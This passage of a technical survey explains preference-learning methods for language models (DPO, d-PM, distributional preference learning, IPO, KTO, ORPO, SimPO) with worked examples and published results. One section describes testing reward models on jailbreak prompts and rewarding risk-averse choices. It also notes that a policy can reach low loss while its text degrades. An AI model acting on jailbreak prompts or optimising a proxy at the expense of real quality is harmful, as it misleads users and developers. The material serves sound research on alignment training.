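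To check GPT-4 as a judge, the researchers had 25 volunteers, all current or recent Stanford students or visitors, compare summaries of Reddit posts. The volunteers preferred DPO at temperature 0.25 to PPO at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when prompted to pick a precise and concise summary, and 47% when prompted only to pick the one that covered the important points better. The paper's main results use the first prompt because its win rates were closer to the human ones.

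The human result favours DPO, but the true preference could be close to even. The judgements covered about 150 pairs of summaries, most of them judged by two people, which gives a margin of error of roughly six to eight points. In this comparison, two people agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with a person 67% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a judge as another volunteer, and volunteers often disagreed. GPT-4 also made plain mistakes. In one dialogue example, the user asks for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answers nine and then rambles, while the chosen reply in the dataset is "11". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's reply and called it accurate.

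### How strong the PPO baselines were

The results show that DPO could match the PPO systems in the paper. How far they apply to PPO in general depends on how good those systems were, and there are reasons to doubt their quality in each task.

In the sentiment task, PPO with the true reward and DPO optimised the same objective, but PPO used better information. A perfect optimiser with the true reward would have done at least as well as DPO. PPO's lower reward must therefore come from imperfect optimisation, even though the researchers had normalised the rewards and tuned the settings further than the standard software does. This is fair evidence that PPO is hard to optimise, but not that learning a reward model first is a mistake.

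On TL;DR, the volunteers also compared PPO with the supervised model that it had started from, and preferred PPO's summaries by only 57% to 43%. Human judges had preferred summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues to human-written references about 65% of the time, after a control for length. Rafailov and colleagues' PPO system scored 57% with GPT-4 as the judge, so the two results are not directly comparable, but nothing suggests that it was as strong as the original. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a later reproduction of the original system, attributed its success to specific implementation and design choices. However, Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO either. They used β = 0.5 for TL;DR and 0.1 elsewhere, without a serious search for a better value.

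The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model for the same dataset but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. They then used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO because both optimise the same reward. Best-of-128 is a demanding comparison, but the result does not show an improvement over PPO.

SLiC-HF was tested against a stronger baseline than DPO, since its human evaluation compared it with outputs from the system that had established PPO's reputation in summarisation. Yet DPO became the widely used method. Lambert attributes this partly to luck and partly to DPO's effectiveness, and adds that people took several months to find suitable data and the unusually low learning rates that DPO needs. He also reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in later controlled studies.

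### What DPO assumes

The equivalence between DPO and reward-model RLHF is exact only under several conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward function behind all of them.
- The KL-penalised objective, with the chosen β and reference policy, describes what the developer wants.
- The reference policy is fixed and gives every response a probability above zero.
- The policy network can represent the optimal policy, and training finds the minimum of the loss.
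- The comparisons are numerous and varied enough to determine the reward gaps between all the responses that matter.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied the case where the first four hold and the data are finite. For simplicity, they assumed that rewards are linear in one set of features and that log-probabilities, apart from normalisation, are linear in another. Under these assumptions, the error from limited data depends on the number of reward features in reward-model RLHF and on the number of policy features in DPO. If judging responses takes fewer features than producing them, the separate reward model needs less data. So even when the two methods have the same ideal solution, one may get closer to it than the other with the same comparisons.

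The condition on the data is the hardest to meet. DPO's loss includes only the responses in the dataset, and for each pair it constrains only the ratio of their probabilities. If the example's dataset compares C with B and does not include A, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.036 and C 0.064 has the same implicit-reward gap between C and B as the optimal policy, and the same loss. Both B and C are less likely than they were under the reference policy, and the policy usually produces A, the response that people like least. PPO would often sample A from this policy, and the reward model would give it a low score.

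The original recipe reduces this risk by sampling both responses in each pair from the reference policy, so that the data at least represent the model's starting behaviour. In practice, developers prefer to reuse public datasets, which contain responses written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues partly remedy this by first fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which brings the reference policy closer to the data. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* argued that this is not enough. Its method samples pairs from an estimate of the optimal policy, because that is the distribution DPO is meant to learn.

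Because DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry condition, it also still treats annotators as interchangeable. If 73% of the labels favour C over B, DPO trains the model to make C 1.81 times as probable as B, whether the split comes from random noise or consistent disagreement among annotators.

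## Bayesian modelling of disagreement between annotators, 2023

Two papers proposed ways to use the disagreement between annotators that DPO and reward-model RLHF ignore. *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a preference model called d-PM (preference modelling with disagreement), which treats the annotations of a response as a prior and revises it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) replaced the reward model's single score with a distribution of scores.

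### What majority votes and averages lose

When several people judge the same item, developers usually reduce their judgements to one label by majority vote. If two of three annotators find a reply acceptable, it gets the label "acceptable", the same as if all three had agreed.

If two of three annotators accept a reply, averaging preserves the split as a soft label of 0.67, but three people are a small sample. A reply that half the population accepts would get this result 37.5% of the time, and one that 90% accept would get it 24% of the time. Treating each annotation as a separate training example doesn't help much either, because the best prediction under the usual cross-entropy loss is still 0.67.

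Disagreement is common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets and found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Length was the most frequent, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

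Standard reward models barely distinguish these disagreements from agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated five-point scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when the annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and some the other. Training on every annotation separately did not solve the problem. A policy trained on such scores learns to take one side of a divisive question almost as firmly as it learns to give an answer that everyone likes.

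However, some disagreement does not reflect a difference in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes have only a weak preference, or none, and answer because the task requires it. A method that preserves all disagreement also preserves the noise from these answers.

### d-PM: the annotations as a prior

Each human label in d-PM concerns a single response in its context, rather than a comparison between two responses. The label is either a set of acceptable/unacceptable judgements from several annotators or one annotator's estimate of how many people would agree with the text. A small network, a frozen BERT model with a short trainable prefix, takes the context and the response and outputs probabilities for "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The probability of "acceptable" is the preference score.

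Rolf, Malkin and colleagues developed the training method in *Resolving Label Uncertainty with Implicit Posterior Models* (2022) for vague or incomplete labels, such as a photograph labelled only with what it does not show. They observed that a network trained on soft labels makes predictions as uncertain as the labels, while one trained on the most likely label learns from overconfident targets that are often wrong.

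Their solution reverses the usual roles. Annotations normally count as data, but here they form the prior p_i(ℓ) over the label ℓ of example i, and the text x_i is the data. Bayes' rule then also needs a likelihood, the probability of the text given each label. A model that generates text for each label would be expensive to train, so Rolf and colleagues use variational inference instead. The network's output q_i(ℓ) serves as the approximate posterior, and training minimises the free energy

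$$F = -\sum_i\sum_\ell q_i(\ell)\,\log\frac{p(x_i\mid \ell)\,p_i(\ell)}{q_i(\ell)}$$

which is never smaller than the negative log-probability of the texts. They define the likelihood only for texts in the dataset, and require it to sum to 1 over those texts for each label. For a fixed q, the best likelihood under this constraint is

$$p(x_i\mid\ell) = \frac{q_i(\ell)}{\sum_j q_j(\ell)}$$

Putting this into Bayes' rule gives a target for the network:

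$$r_i(\ell) \;\propto\; p_i(\ell)\,\frac{q_i(\ell)}{\sum_j q_j(\ell)}$$

The target for each class is therefore proportional to the prior times the network's current output, divided by that class's total output over the whole dataset. Training minimises the KL divergence between the output and the target, summed over the examples.

### The update in numbers

Suppose two of three annotators accept a reply, so the prior is 0.67 for acceptable and 0.33 for unacceptable. The network currently gives the reply probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and its probabilities over a dataset of three replies add up to 2.0 for acceptable and 1.0 for unacceptable.

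| Class | Prior | Output | Class total | Prior × output ÷ total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.67 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Unacceptable | 0.33 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

The target equals the output, so this reply does not change the network. A soft label would have pulled the output up to 0.67, and a majority vote would have pulled it towards 1.

This is because the prior odds of 2 to 1 cancel against the class totals, which are also 2 to 1. Annotations change the network only when they are more or less favourable than its average output. If four of five annotators had accepted the reply, the target would be 0.75. If they had split evenly, it would be 0.43, because an even split is less favourable than average when the network accepts two thirds of the replies in the dataset.

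The pull also continues past the annotators' own figure. For the reply that four of five accept, the target moves to 0.86 once the output reaches 0.75, and it continues towards 1 if the class totals are held fixed. Rolf and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to turn uncertain labels into confident predictions that differ between examples. This suits a blurred photograph with one correct label better than it suits disagreement between annotators. If 80% of people accept a reply, 0.8 describes their views correctly, and there is no uncertainty to resolve. A real network has to fit many similar texts with few trainable parameters, which limits how far its outputs can drift. The score is still better for ranking replies than for estimating how many people approve of them, and Wang and colleagues use only the ranking.

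The posterior in d-PM is a distribution over two labels for one response, unlike Chu and Ghahramani's posterior over scores. It does not reflect the amount of evidence, so two acceptances out of three give the same prior and target as 200 out of 300.

In practice, Rolf and colleagues compute the class totals within each training batch and report worse results when batches are small and likely to lack examples of some classes. Wang and colleagues used batches of 160. Bahaduri and Letellier, whose student report *A Bayesian Approach for Preference Alignment for Language Models* partly replicates d-PM, found that the d-PM paper derives the divergence KL(q‖r) but its released code minimises KL(r‖q). Rolf and colleagues had proposed both, though only minimising KL(q‖r) is guaranteed to lower the free energy.

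### The contrastive stage

The second stage of d-PM trains a language model already fine-tuned for the task. For each context, the model generates several candidate responses by diverse beam search, which keeps the most probable candidates but penalises those that resemble one another. Wang and colleagues used ten candidates for emotional support and five for moral rules. The preference model then scores and ranks the candidates.

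The training loss is BRIO's margin ranking loss, with candidates ranked by preference score instead of ROUGE. The required margin in log-probability is proportional to the difference in rank, so the margin between the first and tenth candidates is nine times that between the first and second. As in BRIO, another term raises the likelihood of the human-written response.

The only pairwise comparisons in the method are the 45 pairs formed from ten candidates. No person judges these pairs, and the method doesn't use a Bradley–Terry model. Because the loss requires only a ranking, Wang and colleagues could replace d-PM with preference models trained on majority votes, soft labels or separate annotations without changing anything else.

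### Results on two tasks

In the first task, the model acts as a supporter talking to someone in distress. The conversations came from ESConv, a dataset of about 1,000 dialogues, and the preference labels came from another dataset of 17,000 supporter responses, each annotated by two to four experts. The experts sorted the responses into 15 types, such as open questions, warnings and confrontation, and Wang and colleagues counted four of the types as unacceptable. Because the experts did not judge acceptability themselves, disagreement in these labels is more about how to classify a response than about what different people want to hear.

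The table gives results for MultiESC, the strongest of three starting models. BLEU-2 measures how many single words and two-word phrases a response shares with the human-written one. For the human ratings, three annotators imagined themselves as the person seeking help and rated 100 responses on five-point scales. "Consensus" is their estimate of how many people the response would help.

| Preference model | BLEU-2 | Overall quality | Consensus |
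|---|---|---|---|
| None (MultiESC unchanged) | 8.80 | 2.598 | 2.693 |
| Majority vote | 8.27 | 2.598 | 2.763 |
| Soft labels | 8.33 | 2.568 | 2.747 |
| Separate annotations | 8.80 | – | – |
| d-PM | 9.56 | 2.637 | 2.783 |

d-PM has the best figure in every column, but the human gains are very small. An increase of 0.039 in overall quality is what one would get if one rating in 25 went up by a point, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Wide acceptability was the purpose of the method, yet majority voting achieved 0.07 of the 0.09 gain in consensus. The BLEU difference is statistically significant, but it shows that the responses became more like what one supporter wrote, and a response can help many people without resembling that text.

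The second task was to write a moral "rule of thumb" that a chatbot's reply takes for granted, such as "It is okay to not want children or a family." The dataset has about 99,000 rules, and the annotator who wrote each rule also estimated how many people worldwide would agree with it. The prior for this task comes from that single annotator's estimate, since no second annotator judged the same rule.

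With BART-large as the starting model, estimated consensus for 100 generated rules rose from 2.428 to 2.502 with soft labels and to 2.555 with d-PM. The automatic scores changed little. Under beam search, ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, rose from 54.81 to 54.82 with soft labels and to 55.05 with d-PM.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also trained MultiESC by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The contrastive version reached a BLEU-2 of 9.56, compared with 4.81 for the reinforcement-learning version. The contrastive version also trained faster, at 4.36 samples a second compared with 2.65, partly because its candidates were generated before training.

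The speed advantage is plausible, but the quality comparison is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. It included only one reinforcement learning system, which used settings chosen to match the contrastive method and stopped training after 2,400 steps, when its loss was still high. Its BLEU-2 of 4.81 is little more than half of what MultiESC scored before any preference training, which suggests that the run failed. Wang and colleagues suspect that their datasets were too small for reinforcement learning.

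The paper's figures also conflict. In its appendix, the reinforcement-learning version of MultiESC has a BLEU-2 of 8.80, and all eight scores in that row match those of the separate-annotations version, so one row was probably copied by mistake. On moral rules, reinforcement learning beat d-PM in several settings. With the Flan-T5 starting model and random sampling, it scored 45.61 on single-word ROUGE, against 41.78 for d-PM. Wang and colleagues explain that the reinforcement-learning models kept writing phrases like "It is wrong to", which overlap with the reference rules even when the rest is incorrect. If so, the overlap scores are unreliable for this task, including where they favour d-PM.

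Bahaduri and Letellier did not repeat the contrastive stage or the comparison with reinforcement learning, because these required too much computing. They trained only the preference model, using both directions of the KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. They preferred the Jensen–Shannon divergence because of its loss curves, but a lower loss under one divergence than under another does not show that the model is better.

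### Borda count: what an ordinary reward model learns from a divided population

Siththaranjan and colleagues asked what an ordinary reward model learns when annotators disagree. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received.

They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a response beats another. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival they beat. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score. DPO minimises the same loss with its implicit reward as the score, so under the same assumptions its implicit rewards rank responses in the same order.

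The Borda count can disagree with both the majority and the average benefit. In an example from the paper, response D has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response E has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get nothing from D. Response F has a value of 2 for everyone.

| Response | Average value | Win rates | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6.0 | 60% against E, 60% against F | 0.57 |
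| E | 2.8 | 40% against D, 90% against F | 0.60 |
| F | 2.0 | 40% against D, 10% against E | 0.33 |

The count treats a response as tying with itself. D has the highest average value and beats both other responses, but the reward model ranks E first because E beats F so reliably. If the data contained no comparisons with F, D would come first. The winner can therefore depend on which other responses the developers included.

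Borda counts also don't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training on their comparisons removes this information from the chatbot's answers, which greatly harms the few users who need it. Annotators can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences, for instance by marking down a strong rival to the response they favour, a problem familiar from voting theory.

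When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, ranking responses by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average value. But in general, no algorithm can recover the order of average values from comparisons. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. The second response is better on average, but it would be worse on average if its values were 1 and −3. The comparisons split evenly in both cases.

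### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning (DPL) does not overcome this limit, but it can show where the problem occurs. One version of the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and its loss when a beats b is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

The other version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed groups. The formula resembles the prediction rule in Gaussian-process preference learning, but in that method the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, while the spread in DPL represents differences in hidden context, which more data does not remove. The loss treats the scores of a and b as independent, although one person's tastes usually affect both.

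Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The models could predict the objective from the prompt, since the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective.

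In the mean-and-spread version of the model, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model detected the conflict between the two objectives without being given the objective behind each label.

The main experiment tested reward models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B on jailbreaks, prompts crafted to make a chatbot give harmful answers. For each of 187 jailbreak prompts, the researchers paired a safe reply with a harmful one and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply higher. "Risk-averse" models ranked replies by the first percentile of their predicted score distributions, the score a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below.

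| Reward model | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL mean and spread, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL mean and spread, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL ten scores, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL ten scores, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

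Suppose a harmful reply has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2, because it is helpful but dangerous, and a safe refusal has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −3.2, while the refusal's is −0.2.

Both DPL models did worse than the standard one when responses were ranked by their mean score, so the improvement came entirely from risk aversion. Risk aversion reduced the harmful choices from 47 of the 187 pairs under the standard model to 25 under the better DPL model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished chatbot would resist jailbreaks better. The relabelling had also made the hidden conflict stronger than in the original data. Ranking by a low percentile also penalises anything divisive, including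 the grant information in the admissions example.

### Later tests and extensions

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to real disagreement between annotators. Their distributional reward models were better than standard ones at telling apart pairs that divided annotators and pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human scores often cluster or split into opposite poles, which a single mean and spread cannot represent. Its model produced distributions with several peaks more often on examples with stronger disagreement.

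Other researchers model the groups or individuals behind the disagreement. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be improved for one group without making them worse for another. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* adapts the reward to each user.

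The most direct test of the mean-and-spread model gave less favourable results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained it on four datasets with split votes and found it about as accurate as a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. When they used it to train a policy with PPO, the policy's quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, soon fell. Their explanation is that comparisons do not determine the means and spreads uniquely, since doubling all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged. But doubling them also leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, whether by mean or by percentile, so this ambiguity alone cannot explain the poor results.

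Their remedy adds two coarse labels per response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. If the quality exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 0.84 and a threshold of 1 with probability 0.5, it must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. For models trained on MultiPref, adding these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73.2% to between 78% and 82%, and the PPO runs became stable. But the labels came from an existing reward model or from large language models acting as judges, and the baselines did not have them. The gain may therefore come as much from the extra information about quality as from a better account of disagreement.

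## Contrastive objectives that change DPO's assumptions, 2023 to 2024

DPO needs pairwise comparisons and a fixed reference policy, and it assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Within a year of its release, other researchers had published losses that drop each of these requirements. Most of these methods still train on fixed data without a reward model and change only the formula for each pair, so one pair from the three-response example can show what each change does. In that pair, a person prefers C to B, and the reference policy gives B probability 0.3 and C probability 0.2.

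### IPO and the ΨPO objective

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examined why DPO's loss has no minimum when every label agrees. If everyone prefers C to B, fitting the labels requires an infinite score gap between them. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect. Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer C, three independent judges all choose C 51% of the time.

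Azar and colleagues, who first released their paper in October 2023, replaced scores with preference probabilities. Their general objective, ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimization), is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution that supplies the rival responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ turns a probability into its log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as for reward-model RLHF and DPO. But log-odds exaggerate differences near certainty. Raising a win probability from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.5 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4.

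Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, so equal increases in the preference probability q count equally. The policy then maximises the average probability that its response is preferred to one from μ. This is the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed, with each alternative response weighted by how often μ produces it. IPO needs no Bradley–Terry model and can use preferences that form cycles, but it still averages over annotators who disagree.

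Because the identity function is linear, a single label of 1 or 0 is an unbiased estimate of the preference probability, and Azar and colleagues could turn the objective into a loss on individual pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

At β = 1 the target for h is 0.5, which makes C 1.10 times as probable as B. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and C becomes 99 times as probable. If h exceeds its target, training reduces it, whereas in SLiC-HF a pair has no further effect once it passes the margin. If 73% of the labels favour C and 27% favour B, the loss at β = 1 is lowest at h = 0.23.

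Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small problems with two to four possible answers, not on a language model. With two answers, a uniform reference policy and one answer that always wins, DPO's optimum gives the winner probability 1 at any β. Under IPO's optimum, that probability is 0.62 at β = 1 and falls towards 0.5 as β grows. In training runs with three answers, DPO's policy also ended up always giving the answer that beat the others, regardless of β, while IPO's policy stayed closer to the reference policy when β was large.

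In one of their tests, which used four answers with cyclic preferences, IPO chose the fourth answer and DPO chose the first. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth. DPO's choice is puzzling because, with unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons, DPO should rank answers by Borda count, as IPO does. The first answer's Borda count is only 0.50, against 0.69 for the fourth. DPO's choice may therefore reflect uneven sampling or incomplete training rather than a difference between the two objectives.

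*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO limits the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the policy's distance from the reference. In the example, a policy could meet IPO's finite target for B and C while giving A a probability of 0.90. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum only if the data cover every response the reference policy can produce, and show that many policies minimise the loss otherwise.

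### KTO: good and bad labels without pairs

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, which DPO cannot use directly. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed Kahneman–Tversky optimization for such labels. Their preliminary experiment suggested that these labels might be enough. They ran an offline version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama, but it was sensitive to its settings.

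KTO borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, respond less to each further change as they move away from it, and mind losses more than equal gains. In KTO, the outcome is r = log(π/π_ref) for a response, and the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. The losses for a good and a bad response are

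$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U set the importance of good and bad examples. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, so KTO estimates it instead. It matches each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Training treats z₀ as a constant. z₀ is meant to stop the policy from lowering the loss by raising the probability of responses indiscriminately, since that would also raise z₀.

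The link to psychology is loose. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Kahneman and Tversky's value curve with the logistic function because the original was numerically unstable. They also set the weights on good and bad examples, λ_D and λ_U, to 1 by default, which removes loss aversion. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, they generally recommend giving the good ones equal or up to 50% more total weight, whereas loss aversion would give more to the bad ones.

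KTO treats the example pair as two separate examples, with C labelled good and B labelled bad. At the start of training, r and z₀ are zero and each example has a loss of 0.5. With β = 1, each has a gradient weight of 0.25, which falls to 0.20 when r is 1 away from z₀ in either direction and to 0.007 when it is 5 away. DPO, by contrast, gives a weight of 0.993 to a pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round by 5. KTO therefore learns little from examples that the policy gets badly wrong, which helps if they are mislabelled and hurts if they are correctly labelled but difficult.

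In the main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three preference datasets, splitting each pair into a good and a bad example. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the target responses for supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well. Without that stage, KTO did significantly better on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, partly because DPO's responses became much longer and rambling.

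KTO's largest reported gain over DPO was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. With only one response kept from each pair, KTO scored 50.0%. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4 points, and replacing its value curve with one shaped like DPO's lowered it by 11, so the curve seems to account for much of the gain. On a broad test of knowledge, KTO led DPO by only 0.4 points.

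KTO can also use very unbalanced data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B and raised λ_D to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO. On another dataset, OpenAssistant, they trained KTO on one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO beat the fine-tuning targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the data, but each figure had a margin of error of over three points.

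Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles contradictory labels better. If 73% of people prefer C to B and β = 1, DPO's optimal policy still makes B more probable than C when the reference policy makes B more than 2.7 times as probable as C. A KTO update moves the policy towards C whatever the reference probabilities are. However, DPO's result follows from the KL penalty, and RLHF with a reward model has the same optimum. KTO's behaviour also has a drawback. With z₀ fixed, the loss on a response that 73% of labels mark as good keeps falling as the response becomes more probable, just as it would if every label were good.

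### ORPO: preference training during fine-tuning

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and removed the reference policy. They had found that fine-tuning alone does little to separate good responses from bad. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen replies in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the log-probability of the rejected replies rose almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

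Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a contrastive term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w\mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{1-p(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{1-p(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) explains that p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, not the probability of the whole response. A whole response usually has such a small probability that its odds and its probability are almost equal, but averaging over tokens makes the two differ.

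If the chosen response has a mean token probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, the ratio of their probabilities is 1.5 but the ratio of their odds is 2.25. Using odds therefore lowers the contrastive loss from 0.51 to 0.37. Hong and colleagues chose odds because the loss becomes small at a milder separation, so training is less likely to suppress rejected responses so far that it damages the model. The gradient also weights the chosen response more heavily, by 1/(1−0.6) = 2.5 compared with 1/(1−0.4) = 1.67 for the rejected one. Nothing in the loss limits the distance from the starting model, although the fine-tuning term keeps the policy close to the chosen responses.

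For their main result, Hong and colleagues used ORPO to train Mistral-7B on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against GPT-4's, their model won 12.2% of the time. Zephyr-β, a DPO-trained version of the same base model, won 11.0%, but each figure has a standard error of about one point. An ORPO model trained on the uncleaned data won 11.3%.

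ORPO's lead over DPO was larger in Hong and colleagues' own controlled runs, but their DPO baselines were weak. On Llama-2-7B, DPO produced outputs that could not be evaluated. On Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, DPO won 0.8% of comparisons and ORPO won 6.4%. Other tests used OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with a reward model as the judge. On the Helpful and Harmless data, ORPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO at the smallest model size and 71% at the largest. It beat PPO 66% to 79% of the time, but the PPO models were trained with a smaller reward model than the one that judged the results. ORPO's answers to the same prompt also varied less than DPO's.

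### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) dropped the reference policy for another reason, which is that DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference policy, while a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected response had a higher average log-probability per token than the chosen one.

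Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses this average as the reward and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 50 tokens averaging −1.1. Added up, the log-probabilities are −100 and −55, so the chosen response seems far behind simply because it is longer. Using averages puts it 0.1 ahead. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the reward gap is 0.2 and the loss is 1.17. The averages would have to differ by 0.5 for the reward gap to equal the margin, at which point the loss is 0.693.

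The margin γ strengthens the training pressure to separate preferred from rejected responses, but it doesn't cap the separation, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond γ. SimPO therefore has the same problem with unanimous labels as DPO, and it has no reference policy to limit the change. Meng and colleagues found that a low learning rate and varied data kept the policy close to its starting point in practice. They acknowledge that a SimPO policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text deteriorates.

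The SimPO paper tests the method on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a Base and an Instruct version. The Base versions start from a pre-trained model, which is fine-tuned and then trained on UltraFeedback's comparisons. The Instruct versions start from a released chat model, which generates five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate ranking model picks the best and worst for training. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the source of the competing answers.

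| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3 Base | Llama-3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
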